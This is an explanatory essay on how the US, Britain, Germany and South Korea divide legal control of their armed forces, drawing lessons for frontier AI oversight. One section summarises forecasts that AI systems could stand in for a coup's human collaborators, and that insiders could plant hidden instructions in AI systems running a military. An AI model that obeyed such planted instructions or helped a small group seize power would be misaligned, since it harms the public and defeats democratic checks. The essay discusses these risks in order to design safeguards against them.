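# How democracies divide legal authority over their armed forces, and what that suggests for frontier AI

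## The powers that make up control of an army

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected officials, not soldiers, decide what a country's armed forces are for and when they fight. Democracies usually spread that control across several offices. A legislature decides whether there will be an army and pays for it, a defence ministry recruits and equips it, a president or prime minister directs it, and courts can rule that a particular use of it is unlawful. Samuel P. Huntington (1986), in *Civil–Military Relations*, traced the American rule that the legislature raises the army back to the English Bill of Rights of 1689. The Americans had also accused George III, in their Declaration of Independence, of having "affected to render the Military independent of and superior to the Civil Power".

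"Control" here bundles at least six powers, and the law can put each in different hands.

| Power | What it covers | Who holds it over US federal forces |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Deciding that a force may exist, and how large it may be | Congress |
| Funding | Releasing public money for it | Congress |
| Provision | Recruiting, organising, training and equipping it | The Army, Navy and Air Force departments, under rules from Congress |
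| Custody | Physical possession of weapons and other assets | Usually the service that will use them |
| Command | Legal authority to give forces orders that they must obey | The president, then the Secretary of Defense and the commanders below |
| Deployment | Sending forces on an operation | The president, within disputed limits that Congress sets |

Custody and command are the two powers most easily confused. A sergeant with the key to the armoury has custody of the rifles, but the authority to send soldiers into battle with them belongs to the colonel, who has no key.

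### A general who cannot pay, arm or move troops alone

Suppose a general commands ten thousand soldiers and wants to use them to arrest the legislature. If the general's own office also pays the soldiers, stores their ammunition and arranges their transport, the plan needs only the general's decision. Suppose instead that a treasury pays the soldiers, depot officers who report to someone else control the ammunition, and a third office decides whether troops may leave the base. The general still commands the troops but must persuade, deceive or overpower three other people, any of whom can refuse, stall or tell somebody.

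To use invented numbers, if each of the three would go along with an unlawful plan one time in ten, and each decides independently, all three would go along one time in a thousand. Needing all three can also block or delay a good order. If an enemy has crossed the border and each office independently approves a sound request nine times in ten, the troops get everything they need only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each office takes two days and they work in sequence, the troops leave after six days.

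The example assumes that the three officials can tell a bad order from a good one. If they can't, the split obstructs both equally. It also assumes that the officials are independent. If one minister appoints all three and can dismiss them at will, the split still restrains the general but does very little to restrain the minister.

Refusing to pay soldiers takes effect much later than refusing to give them ammunition, because soldiers who have ammunition and were paid last week can still march today. A legislature that stops paying an army may wait months for the effect. For example, Congress failed to fund the US Defense Department by 1 October 2025, the start of the fiscal year, and the gap lasted 42 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), the department entered the gap with $382.4 billion from earlier acts that it had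 not yet committed. It could keep using that money for the purposes in those acts, such as weapons purchases and shipbuilding, and it could take on debts for certain "excepted" activities before new money arrived.

### Two reasons to divide

Lawmakers split these powers to prevent tyranny, whether by a general or by the civilian at the top, and to make the military better at its job.

In a 1793 passage that Liberty Fund reprints, James Madison wrote that those who conduct a war cannot be "proper or safe judges" of whether to start, continue or end it. He compared this to the older principle of separating the sword from the purse, which keeps the people who direct the army from also deciding its funding.

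The second purpose has roots in American military frustration. In 1776, as his army retreated from New York City, George Washington wanted to burn the city to deny the British shelter. Congress, which then directed operations as well as making rules for the army, ordered the troops to do no damage. Washington resented the order but followed it. In his separate section of *Commander in Chief Clause*, which he wrote with fellow law professor Vladeck, Ramsey tells this story and argues that the drafters of 1787 deliberately left the direction of operations off Congress's list of powers. Alexander Hamilton defended the result as more effective, because directing a war calls for "the exercise of power by a single hand".

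The performance argument can therefore favour concentrating authority at one point and dividing it at another. Congress makes the general rules, and one person runs the campaign in the hope of moving faster than the general slowed by three reluctant officials.

One way to tell which purpose a division of authority serves is to check whether it lets anyone refuse the person at the top. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, for instance, more clearly separated those who prepare US forces from those who command them in operations, but both groups answer to the same Secretary of Defense. This may well help the US run wars better, but it gives nobody a veto over the secretary or the president.

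Some dispute that dividing control keeps soldiers obedient. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington argued in 1956 that the American arrangement "obstructs the achievement of civilian control". His 1986 essay argues that this happens because a force that answers to two authorities can play one off against the other. Officers who testify to congressional committees have some choice in how loyally they defend the president's policy, and they may be able to undermine that policy by cooperating quietly with influential members of Congress.

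This is a real drawback, though a less serious one than a coup. Huntington himself says the central military institutions have never seriously challenged civilian authority, in peace or war. He attributes this record to a public culture suspicious of the military and an officer corps that came to value staying out of politics. If that is right, some of the credit given to statutes belongs to these habits, which weakens the case for relying on legal design.

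### What the US Constitution assigns to whom

In the Constitutional Literacy Institute's *The U.S. Constitution, 1789*, Congress's main military powers fill six consecutive clauses of Article I, section 8. Congress may:

- declare war;
- "raise and support Armies", with a two-year limit on each grant of money;
- "provide and maintain a Navy", with no such limit;
- make rules for the government and regulation of the land and naval forces;
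- provide for calling out the militia to "execute the Laws of the Union, suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions";
- provide for organising, arming and disciplining the militia, while the states appoint its officers and train it.

Under section 9, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Under section 10, no state may keep troops in peacetime unless Congress consents.

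The president's list of powers is much shorter. Article II, section 2 makes the president commander in chief of the army and navy, and of the state militias "when called into the actual Service of the United States". The president also nominates officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president appoint lesser officers alone.

Congress therefore holds the powers of authorisation and funding, and the president holds command. Supporters of the new Constitution cited this division in its favour. *Federalist* No. 24 reassured readers worried about standing armies that the whole power of raising them lay with the legislature. The Constitution contains nothing on custody of weapons and very little on who should carry out provision, so later Congresses had to settle those matters by statute.

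The militia clauses divide control a second time, between the nation and the states. The convention adopted this division even though Madison had remarked that control of the militia "did not seem in its nature to be divisible between two distinct ...".

The commander-in-chief clause has caused the most trouble. Huntington points out that it is the only clause in the Constitution that grants power by naming an office instead of describing a function. It makes the president commander in chief without specifying what a commander in chief may do. Prakash, a legal scholar, reads the title as granting modest power, because eighteenth-century assemblies routinely gave their commanders in chief intrusive instructions. Several presidents have read it as granting a power that Congress cannot limit.

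### Statutes, money and court orders

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass in identical wording and the president signs. If the president vetoes it, two thirds of each house can still enact it. A president can therefore make a limit on the use of troops much harder to pass by vetoing it, because Congress then needs two thirds of each house instead of a majority.

The US Code is the official collection of permanent federal statutes, arranged by subject into numbered "titles". Title 10 covers the armed forces and Title 32 the National Guard. Lawyers cite a provision by title and section. For example, "Section 251" of Title 10, listed in Brookings' *Domestic Military Deployments*, allows a president to send troops to suppress an insurrection at a state's request. The title numbers are also shorthand for the legal authority a soldier is serving under.

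Congress pays for the military in two steps. The first is the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and restrictions and authorises sums for particular programmes. The act for fiscal 2025 authorised $883.7 billion, but the act does not provide any money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on it explains. Congress also uses the act to set the size of the forces. A draft for fiscal 2027 from the House Armed Services Committee, for example, has separate sections on the authorised numbers of personnel, or "end strengths", for active and reserve forces.

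The second step is the appropriation, a statute that allows an agency to draw money from the Treasury for a stated purpose. The purpose can be very specific. A November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) assigns $56,052,343,000 to pay, allowances, travel and retirement contributions for the active-duty Army. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated $839.2 billion to the Defense Department, including $193.3 billion for military personnel. When Congress is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, which typically lets agencies operate at about the previous year's rate for anywhere from a day to a full year (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer* on appropriations, 2024).

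Either step can stall. In July 2026 the House passed its authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that a Senate motion to end debate on taking up the companion bill failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because such motions typically need 60 votes.

Congress can also use money to separate the powers of provision and deployment, which usually go together. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that with government funding due to expire on 11 December 2026, Senate Republicans were increasingly open to a Democratic proposal. The proposal could block money for offensive operations against Iran while paying to replace the munitions that US forces had used up. On 3 December it was still unclear whether President Trump and House Republicans would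 accept the deal.

Courts exercise control mainly through injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. A judge can punish violations as contempt. After the Trump administration sent troops to Los Angeles in 2025, a federal judge ruled that the deployment broke the law against using federal soldiers as police and, according to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, ordered the administration to end it. A judge can issue an injunction within days or weeks, far faster than a legislature can pass a budget, but a higher court can suspend it during an appeal.

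### Regulars, reserves and the National Guard

Regular forces are full-time professionals in federal service. Reserves are mostly part-time. They train for some of the year, and the federal government can call them to active duty. The Army Reserve, for example, is always a federal force, and no governor commands it.

The National Guard's odd legal position comes from its origins in the militia. A history on the website of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces describes two tracks of land service in Britain and colonial America. Professional soldiers could fight in any war, at home or abroad, while militiamen served only in defensive conflicts and only within Britain or, in America, their own colony. Today's Guard members belong to both tracks because they enlist in a state force and a federal reserve at the same time.

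Each state's National Guard normally answers to its governor. When the president calls it into federal service (federalization), command moves to the president and its members serve in Title 10 status alongside regular troops. Title 32 status is an intermediate arrangement in which the governor keeps command and the federal government pays. The District of Columbia has no governor, and its Guard is always under the president.

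### Frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and practice tasks, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs better. Those numbers, called weights, make up the model, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Deployment means making a model available for use, inside or outside the company. People have begun to compare authority over training, weights and deployment with authority over armies because they expect some of the same dangers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, warns that developers may acquire abilities once associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have. It adds that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, while one that relied on advanced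 AI might need only a small group. With such AI, the general could have software do the jobs of the paymaster, the depot officer and the transport clerk, and it would obey him unless someone had built it to refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that insiders could plant instructions in the AI systems that run an automated military, and that a leading company might even build such a force from scratch. Both works are forecasting, and neither describes a seizure of power that has happened.

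## An army whose legal basis must be renewed

A president's veto puts the burden on those who want to limit the use of troops. English legislators reversed that burden in 1689 by letting the crown discipline an army for only a few months at a time. The government had to keep asking Parliament to renew that power, which would lapse if Parliament did nothing.

### The Bill of Rights and the Mutiny Acts

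James II had kept a large army in peacetime, and this was one of the charges against him after he fled England in 1688. Parliament responded in the Bill of Rights of 1689, which declared that keeping a standing army within the kingdom in peacetime, "unless it be with consent of Parliament, is against law". The clause covers only armies kept at home in peacetime, and it sets no penalty and no procedure for giving or withdrawing consent.

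The procedure came out of a mutiny in March 1689. The new king, William III, had ordered a Scottish regiment at Ipswich to sail for the Netherlands, but it declared for the deposed James II and marched north. Dutch troops caught the mutineers. Under the common law, however, a soldier in peacetime was an ordinary subject, so a jury could convict him of murder or theft but not of disobeying his colonel.

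Within weeks Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which let courts-martial (courts made up of officers) sentence soldiers to death for mutiny or desertion. Its preamble justified this by "this exigence of affairs", and the act expired on 10 November, about seven months later. Parliament then passed one replacement after another, usually for a year. Probably no one in 1689 planned a lasting check on the crown, but a king who wanted a disciplined army now needed Parliament's approval every year. Short grants of tax money gave him another reason to call Parliament regularly. Charles I had once ruled for eleven years without calling one.

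The Mutiny Acts once lapsed for nearly four years. England made peace with France in 1697, and the House of Commons, which wanted most of the wartime army gone, let the act expire in April 1698. No new one took effect until early 1702, when another war with France was close. During the lapse, officers had little legal power to punish their soldiers, yet the army neither dissolved nor rebelled. It shrank because of a separate act of 1699, which cut the force in England to 7,000 native-born men, so that William had to send his Dutch guards home. The episode is evidence against the idea that expiry alone can disband an army, but it is weak evidence because the army was small and had no war to fight.

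Parliament treated the navy differently. A statute of 1661 had already put naval discipline on a permanent footing, and later naval codes had no expiry date either. The usual explanation is that soldiers, unlike a fleet, can patrol a town, collect taxes or shut the doors of Parliament. Oliver Cromwell had used soldiers to throw the House of Commons out of its chamber in 1653. Parliament brought naval discipline into the renewal cycle only in 1971, and by then fear of a standing army had little to do with the decision.

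### Five-year acts and yearly orders

In 1881 Parliament put army law into one long code, which it kept in force by passing a short act each year. In 1955 it replaced the yearly acts with the arrangement Britain still uses, which has two time limits.

An act of Parliament sets a final expiry date for the law, about five years away. Until then, the law expires every twelve months unless both houses approve an Order in Council, a formal order that the monarch makes on ministers' advice. An order cannot extend the law past the final date. Members can approve or reject an order but cannot amend it, whereas they can amend a bill as much as a majority likes. The change of 1955 therefore left Parliament with a chance to reject the law every year but a chance to amend it only about every five years.

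The law now on this cycle is the Armed Forces Act 2006. It replaced separate disciplinary regimes for the navy, army and air force, as the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe, and has governed all three since 2009. Parliament renewed it in 2011, 2016 and 2021. In July 2025 the defence minister Lord Coaker asked the House of Lords to approve the last yearly order of the current cycle. He told peers that the Act would expire on 14 December 2026 unless a new act was in place, according to Hansard's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025).

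### The renewal due in 2026

The government introduced its bill eleven months before the deadline. These are the main stages listed on the UK Parliament's official page for the bill, *Armed Forces Bill* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Introduction in the House of Commons |
| 26 January | Second reading, the debate on the bill's principles |
| 24 March to 16 April | Hearings and amendments in a special select committee |
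| 14 May | Reintroduction in a new session of Parliament |
| 2 June | Debate in a committee of the whole House |
| 22 June | Final Commons stages |
| 6 July | Second reading in the House of Lords |
| 20 and 27 October | Final Lords stages, with amendments |
| 24 November | Commons consideration of the Lords' amendments |
| 1 December | Lords consideration of the Commons' response |

On 24 November the Commons did not accept all of the Lords' amendments, so the bill went back to the Lords. A bill becomes law only when both houses agree on the text and the monarch gives royal assent. UK Parliament listed no royal assent by 5 December, nine days before the 2006 Act was due to expire. According to *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Mills, 2026), clause 1 as introduced would allow the 2006 Act to be renewed by yearly orders until the end of 2031.

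### What would stop on the expiry date

If the deadline passed with no new act, a soldier who punched a civilian could still go to prison, because the ordinary criminal courts would carry on. But commanding officers and courts-martial could not punish a soldier who ignored a lawful order or deserted. Mills explains that members of the forces have no contract of employment. They would still owe allegiance to the king, which the Ministry of Defence describes as essentially a duty to obey lawful orders, but nobody could enforce it.

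Discipline is the largest loss, but Coaker's list of what the 2006 Act covers also includes enlistment, pay, the redress of complaints, the service courts and the office that prosecutes in them.

Much would stay the same. The government would still own the weapons and have the money Parliament had already granted. The Reserve Forces Act 1996, which governs how reservists are called up, would stay in force because it is a separate statute. Ministers would also keep the crown's old power to decide where troops go, since parliamentary votes on sending them abroad are a separate practice.

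People disagree about whether the army itself would become illegal. Lord Craig of Radley told the Lords in 2025 that the yearly order "keeps His Majesty's Armed Forces legal", and Forces News' October 2026 report *Armed Forces Bill* describes the bill as Parliament's official consent to a standing force. The old Mutiny Acts recited that consent, but the Bill of Rights does not require consent to take this form, and Parliament also votes every year on the forces' money and maximum size. The army also continued to exist from 1698 to 1702 without a Mutiny Act. It is therefore more likely that Britain could lawfully keep the army but not discipline it, though no modern court has had to decide the point.

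When the army's legal basis expires, a general who wants to arrest the legislature still has troops, ammunition and trucks, but loses the legal power to punish soldiers who refuse. That changes nothing if the soldiers follow out of loyalty, but it could change a great deal if most of them follow because they fear a court-martial. A government that stopped calling Parliament would lose the same power within a year.

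### The American version expires in the budget

The US Constitution adapted the idea by limiting each grant of money for the army to two years. Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 26 that this limit would force every new Congress to debate in public whether to keep an army at all.

Critics at the time complained that Britain's army needed a fresh vote every year, while America's would need one only every two years. Madison answered in *Federalist* No. 41 that Parliament kept to one year by choice and could set any other period, while Congress could never go beyond two. He was right about Britain. In 1955 Parliament extended the period from one year to five by passing an ordinary act, and it could abolish the expiry date the same way.

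The American limit is harder to remove but covers less. US military law has no expiry date, so a soldier whose pay stops must still obey orders. In 1904 the Justice Department advised that the two-year limit applies to supporting an army in the strict sense, not to the weapons it uses. Congress now commonly lets the Defense Department commit procurement money over three years and shipbuilding money over five. This is partly why the department still had money to spend when its funding lapsed in 2025. During that lapse, the administration found roughly $8 billion in unspent research money and used some of it to pay the troops.

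Still, Congress can more easily stop funding an army when the funding must be renewed. To end permanent funding over a president's veto, it would need 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. But 218 representatives are enough to refuse new funding, and so are 41 senators, because they can usually keep a debate from ending.

### Whether Parliament could refuse

The best-known British attempt to use the Mutiny Act as a threat came in 1784. George III had dismissed a government with a majority in the Commons and installed William Pitt the Younger, who lacked one. Pitt's opponents, led by Charles James Fox, expected the king to call an election and wanted to prevent it. The Mutiny Act was due to expire on 25 March, so they postponed the bill to renew it. If the king dissolved Parliament before the bill passed, he would be left with an army and no legal means of controlling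 it. The tactic worked for about two months. Opinion in the country then moved towards Pitt, Fox's majority fell to a single vote on 8 March, and the opposition let the bill through. The king dissolved Parliament later that month, and Pitt won the election easily.

So the threat was credible enough to delay a king, at least while those making it had enough votes. They were using the army only as leverage in a dispute over who should govern.

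Refusal has since become much less likely. A modern British government normally holds office because it has a majority in the Commons, so ministers already lead the body whose consent the army needs. The check constrains a general, or a king at odds with Parliament, far more than a prime minister with a hundred-seat majority. In the 2025 debate on the yearly order, Coaker spent much of the opening speech on military housing, cadets and the government's defence review, and called the order a "small token of providing consent". Lord Craig and Lord Lancaster of Kimbolton, a former defence minister, both supported the order at once and moved on to other subjects.

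The House of Lords, which the government does not control in the same way, is in a stronger position in theory. The Commons can usually override the Lords on a bill, but doing so takes about a year, which may be too long for a bill with a December deadline. The Lords can also reject a yearly order outright. Peers have used this position to seek smaller changes. In October 2026 they defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 to add a minimum standard for military accommodation, Forces News reported. Nobody was proposing to let military discipline lapse over accommodation, and if the dispute had put renewal at risk, the government could have asked Parliament to rush through a bill containing only clause 1.

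I think Parliament's threat not to renew the army's legal basis is weak mainly because the penalty is so large. If Parliament refused, every soldier in the country would be free to ignore orders, and no responsible opposition wants that during a war in Europe. American funding gaps do far less damage, and legislators let them happen. Anyone who designs a power to expire, including a renewable licence for AI developers, has to choose a penalty that the executive would badly want to avoid but the legislature would be willing to impose.

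### What routine renewal still does

Even when nobody opposes renewal, it puts a bill about the armed forces before Parliament every five years, and the bill includes other changes too. A memorandum from the Ministry of Defence (2026) lists 56 clauses in the bill that reached the Lords, with the renewal itself in clause 1.

The Armed Forces Covenant, a statement of what the nation owes to those who serve, shows how campaigners can return to an issue each time the law is renewed. The 2011 act put the covenant's principles into law. Lord Craig tried to amend that bill, and in 2021 he and other peers pressed for a duty on central government to take account of the covenant. As a compromise, the 2021 act placed the duty on bodies such as local councils and the health service, and only for housing, healthcare and education. The 2026 bill extends it to central government and to a dozen or so further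 subjects. Campaigners who lose one of these arguments know roughly when the next bill will arrive, which is not true in most areas of law.

Armed forces bills also receive closer scrutiny than usual. They traditionally go to a select committee set up for the purpose, which can take evidence, visit bases and amend the bill line by line. These committees vary in thoroughness. Mills records that the 2006, 2011 and 2021 committees published special reports on their findings, but the 2016 committee did not. The 2026 committee also published one, according to Hansard's *Bill, not amended in the Select Committee, considered in Committee* (2026).

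Lord Lancaster, who had been the minister responsible for two earlier renewals, was less flattering. He told the Lords that the ministry is not set up for legislation and had sometimes failed to make changes it wanted because "we simply ran out of time". A fixed deadline guarantees a review, but the people responsible may not be prepared for it.

Ministers can also use the renewal to loosen controls. Under the current law they can recall former regulars only in cases of imminent national danger, a great emergency or an attack on the United Kingdom. The 2026 bill would also allow recall for "warlike operations" and raise the maximum age for recall to 65. It would end a form of parliamentary oversight too. Parliament approves the maximum size of the forces in yearly votes called Votes A, and *Armed Forces Bill 2026*, a government summary, lists the removal of Votes A reporting for the reserves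 among the bill's changes.

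## Votes by legislatures on the use of force

Legislatures that want a say in a particular use of troops vote on that use, because letting an army's whole legal basis lapse is too drastic a way to stop one operation. Germany's parliament votes before the troops leave. An American president can start an operation before Congress votes but then faces a time limit. British ministers don't need a vote but often hold one. South Korea's National Assembly can cancel martial law after the president declares it.

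### Germany: a mandate before departure

In the early 1990s German ships helped monitor an embargo on the former Yugoslavia, German crews flew in NATO radar planes over Bosnia, and German soldiers joined a United Nations mission in Somalia. Members of parliament challenged these missions before the Federal Constitutional Court. In July 1994 the court ruled that Germany could take part in such missions, but that the government must normally get prior approval from the Bundestag, the elected lower house. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not state this requirement outright, so the judges inferred it from the articles that involve parliament in military affairs and from German constitutional practice since 1918.

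The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 turned the judgment into a procedure:

1. **Request.** The government tells the Bundestag the mission's task, area, legal basis, planned duration and expected cost, and the maximum number of soldiers.
2. **Vote.** The Bundestag accepts or rejects the request by simple majority and cannot amend it. A small, low-risk mission goes ahead without a debate unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for one within seven days.
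3. **Mandate.** The troops work within the ceiling and the time limit, which is usually a year or less. The government must return to the Bundestag if it wants more soldiers or more time.
4. **Recall.** The Bundestag can withdraw its consent at any point, and the government must then end the mission.

The Bundestag has approved practically every request to deploy soldiers, because a chancellor normally has a majority there. The closest vote was in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to offer up to 3,900 soldiers for the American campaign that followed the September 11 attacks. Some members of the governing coalition objected, so Schröder combined the request with a vote of confidence. He needed 334 votes and got 336.

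The Constitutional Court can also enforce the rule, though slowly. In 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, German crews flew radar patrols over Turkey without a Bundestag vote. In 2008, five years after the crews had gone home, the court ruled that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval.

German law also moves command of the armed forces from the defence minister to the chancellor in wartime. Article 65a of the Basic Law gives the minister command in peacetime. The chancellor sets overall policy and can have the minister dismissed, but does not give the forces orders. If an armed attack on Germany has begun or is imminent, the government can ask the Bundestag to declare a state of defence. This requires two thirds of the votes cast, including at least half of all members, and the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Once the federal president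 has proclaimed the state of defence, Article 115b transfers command to the chancellor.

A chancellor therefore can't take command by announcing an emergency. If parliament can't meet, a joint committee of 48 members from the two chambers can decide in its place. If an attack is under way and neither body can decide in time, a state of defence is treated as declared from the moment the attack began. Germany has never declared a state of defence.

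### The United States: sixty days, then an argument

American presidents of both parties have usually consulted their own lawyers instead of Congress before a first strike. Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* describes the Justice Department's two-part test: whether the operation serves an important enough national interest, and whether its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" amount to war in the constitutional sense.

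The War Powers Resolution, which Congress enacted in 1973 over Richard Nixon's veto, sets out Congress's role after the president has deployed forces. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Sixty days after the report is submitted or due, whichever is earlier, the president must stop using those forces unless Congress has authorised the operation. The president can extend this deadline by up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the extra time to withdraw safely.

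The 1973 law also let Congress end an operation sooner by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without the president's signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties without giving the president a chance to veto. Most lawyers think this made the concurrent resolution unenforceable. Congress can use a joint resolution instead, but the president can veto it. As Just Security points out, this reversed the original default, because a president who wants to keep fighting can now do so unless two thirds of each house vote to override a veto.

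On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. Trump ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, but the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April and on 19 April fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" and that the deadline therefore did not matter.

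Few specialists accepted this. The clock also runs while hostilities are imminent, and a blockade works by threatening force. In *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, published by Executive Functions, the law professor Jack Goldsmith called the reading implausible but showed that Trump had precedents. Ronald Reagan's administration treated clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own report. Barack Obama's administration argued in 2011 that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities". Trump told reporters that the law was unconstitutional, according to CBS News, but he did not rely on that claim in the letter.

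Members of Congress had forced 21 votes on withdrawal by 19 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). The main results below come from Anderson's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (JURIST, 2026), the Associated Press's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) and IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026).

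| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Result on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | Rejected, 47–53 |
| 16 April | House | Rejected, 213–214 |
| 30 April | Senate | Rejected, 47–50 |
| 3 June | House | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | Passed the House's June resolution, 50–48 |
| 23 July | Both | House passed a second resolution; Senate rejected a similar one |
| 15 September | House | Passed a third, 220–204 |
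| 24 September | Senate | Rejected, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate | Rejected the House's September resolution, 48–51 |

The June resolution was the first concurrent resolution to pass both houses under the 1973 law (DeCamp, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, 2026). Its sponsor, Representative Gregory Meeks, insisted that it was binding (quoted in Defense One, 2026). The White House Office of Management and Budget took the opposite view, writing that such resolutions "lack the force of law" under *Chadha* (*Statement of Administration Policy*, 2026).

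Two weeks later the United States was fighting Iran again. Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed on 7 July, and The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) described the letter as opening a new 60-day window. Even by that count, the window closed in early September, and the war was still going on in late November.

The votes didn't end the war, but the law did have some influence. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, changed sides on 30 April explicitly because the 60 days were running out. Goldsmith also thinks it telling that an administration with very broad views of presidential power still wrote to Congress instead of openly defying the deadline.

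The remaining checks on the president are the courts and the budget. Goldsmith expects judges to stay out of the dispute, as they always have. Anderson is less sure, because judges have often dismissed such cases on the ground that Congress as a body had not opposed the president. The June resolution weakens that reason, although the Senate's later votes let the government argue that Congress has since changed its mind. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) suggests that service members would have the best claim to sue. The first notable suit came instead from an Iranian-American advocacy group, as Gardenswartz reported in September in *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* (2026).

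Congress's power over money is more certain. *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that Trump wants an extra $67 billion for the war. Refusing it would not stop the fighting at once. In late November, Trump said the war was already "funded" through January, when Democrats take control of Congress (The Delaware Dispatch, *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers*, 2026).

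### Britain: a custom that ministers can set aside

British ministers send troops abroad under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch personally and that ministers now use without a statute. They can legally start a war without asking Parliament.

The modern British custom of asking the House of Commons before using force dates from 18 March 2003, when Tony Blair let members vote on invading Iraq. They approved the invasion by 412 to 149, two days before it began, with British troops already waiting in Kuwait. In 2011 the government's *Cabinet Manual* recorded a convention that the Commons should have an opportunity to debate the matter before ministers commit troops, except in an emergency. Politicians treat conventions as binding, but courts do not enforce them.

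The convention had its greatest effect in August 2013. After a chemical attack near Damascus, David Cameron asked the Commons to support military action in principle and promised a second vote before British forces took part. Members rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272. Cameron could legally have gone ahead, but he immediately announced that the government would not.

In April 2018 Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without a vote, two days before Parliament was due back from holiday. May argued that the strikes needed speed and secrecy, and that she could not share all the intelligence behind them. Critics replied that she could have recalled Parliament. The Commons debated the strikes afterwards, and May stayed in office. A convention with an emergency exception is weak when the prime minister alone decides what counts as an emergency.

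### South Korea: a vote with soldiers in the building

South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly's consent before troops go abroad. In a war or comparable emergency, the president can declare martial law at home without the Assembly's prior consent, but must lift it if a majority of all members, 151 out of 300, demand this.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government. Around half an hour later the army's martial law commander banned all activity by the National Assembly, including the vote that could end martial law. Special forces flew to the Assembly by helicopter. Police blocked its gates, and some members climbed the fence. At about 1 a.m. all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

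The soldiers had weapons and a head start, but people inside and outside the military slowed them down. The helicopters needed permission to enter restricted airspace over Seoul, and an officer in a different command delayed them for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain their purpose. Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors, and crowds blocked vehicles outside. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag members out and had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving such orders. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their tasks half-heartedly.

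The constitutional rule still mattered, because it gave members a definite step to take and made clear to everyone else when martial law had lost its legal basis. But it could work only if members reached the chamber. In July 2025 the Assembly therefore amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from its grounds without the speaker's permission, and to make it a crime to stop members or staff from entering. Under the amended law, the president still acts first and the Assembly votes afterwards.

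### Timing, defaults and enforcement

| Rule | When the legislature votes | If it does not vote | Who enforces the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German deployments | Before, or promptly after in an emergency | Troops stay at home | Constitutional Court |
| US hostilities | After they begin | On paper they end after 60 to 90 days; in practice they can continue | Congress, mainly through money |
| British deployments | Usually before, by custom | Ministers may go ahead | Voters and members of Parliament |
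| South Korean martial law | After the declaration | It continues | Constitutional Court, and people on the spot |

Whether a military operation can continue without the legislature's approval matters more than the size of the majority. In June 2026 both houses of Congress voted to leave the war, but Trump could keep fighting with the support of just over a third of one house, which is enough to sustain a veto. A German government that lost such a vote would have had to bring its troops home.

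The default also determines who must cast a politically difficult vote. Republicans who opposed withdrawal never had to vote for the war, and some might have refused. The Brookings experts discussed a much shorter deadline as one reform. This would raise the question of authorizing a war sooner, but it would accomplish little unless Congress also defined "hostilities" and cut off funding automatically at the deadline.

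### Speed and secrecy

Critics of requiring a vote before using force argue that it warns the enemy and loses time. A public debate in February about whether to bomb Tehran would have given Khamenei a chance to hide. Some senators made a related argument after the war began. *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) quotes Todd Young, a Republican, warning that the danger would grow "if we limit the President's military options at this critical moment".

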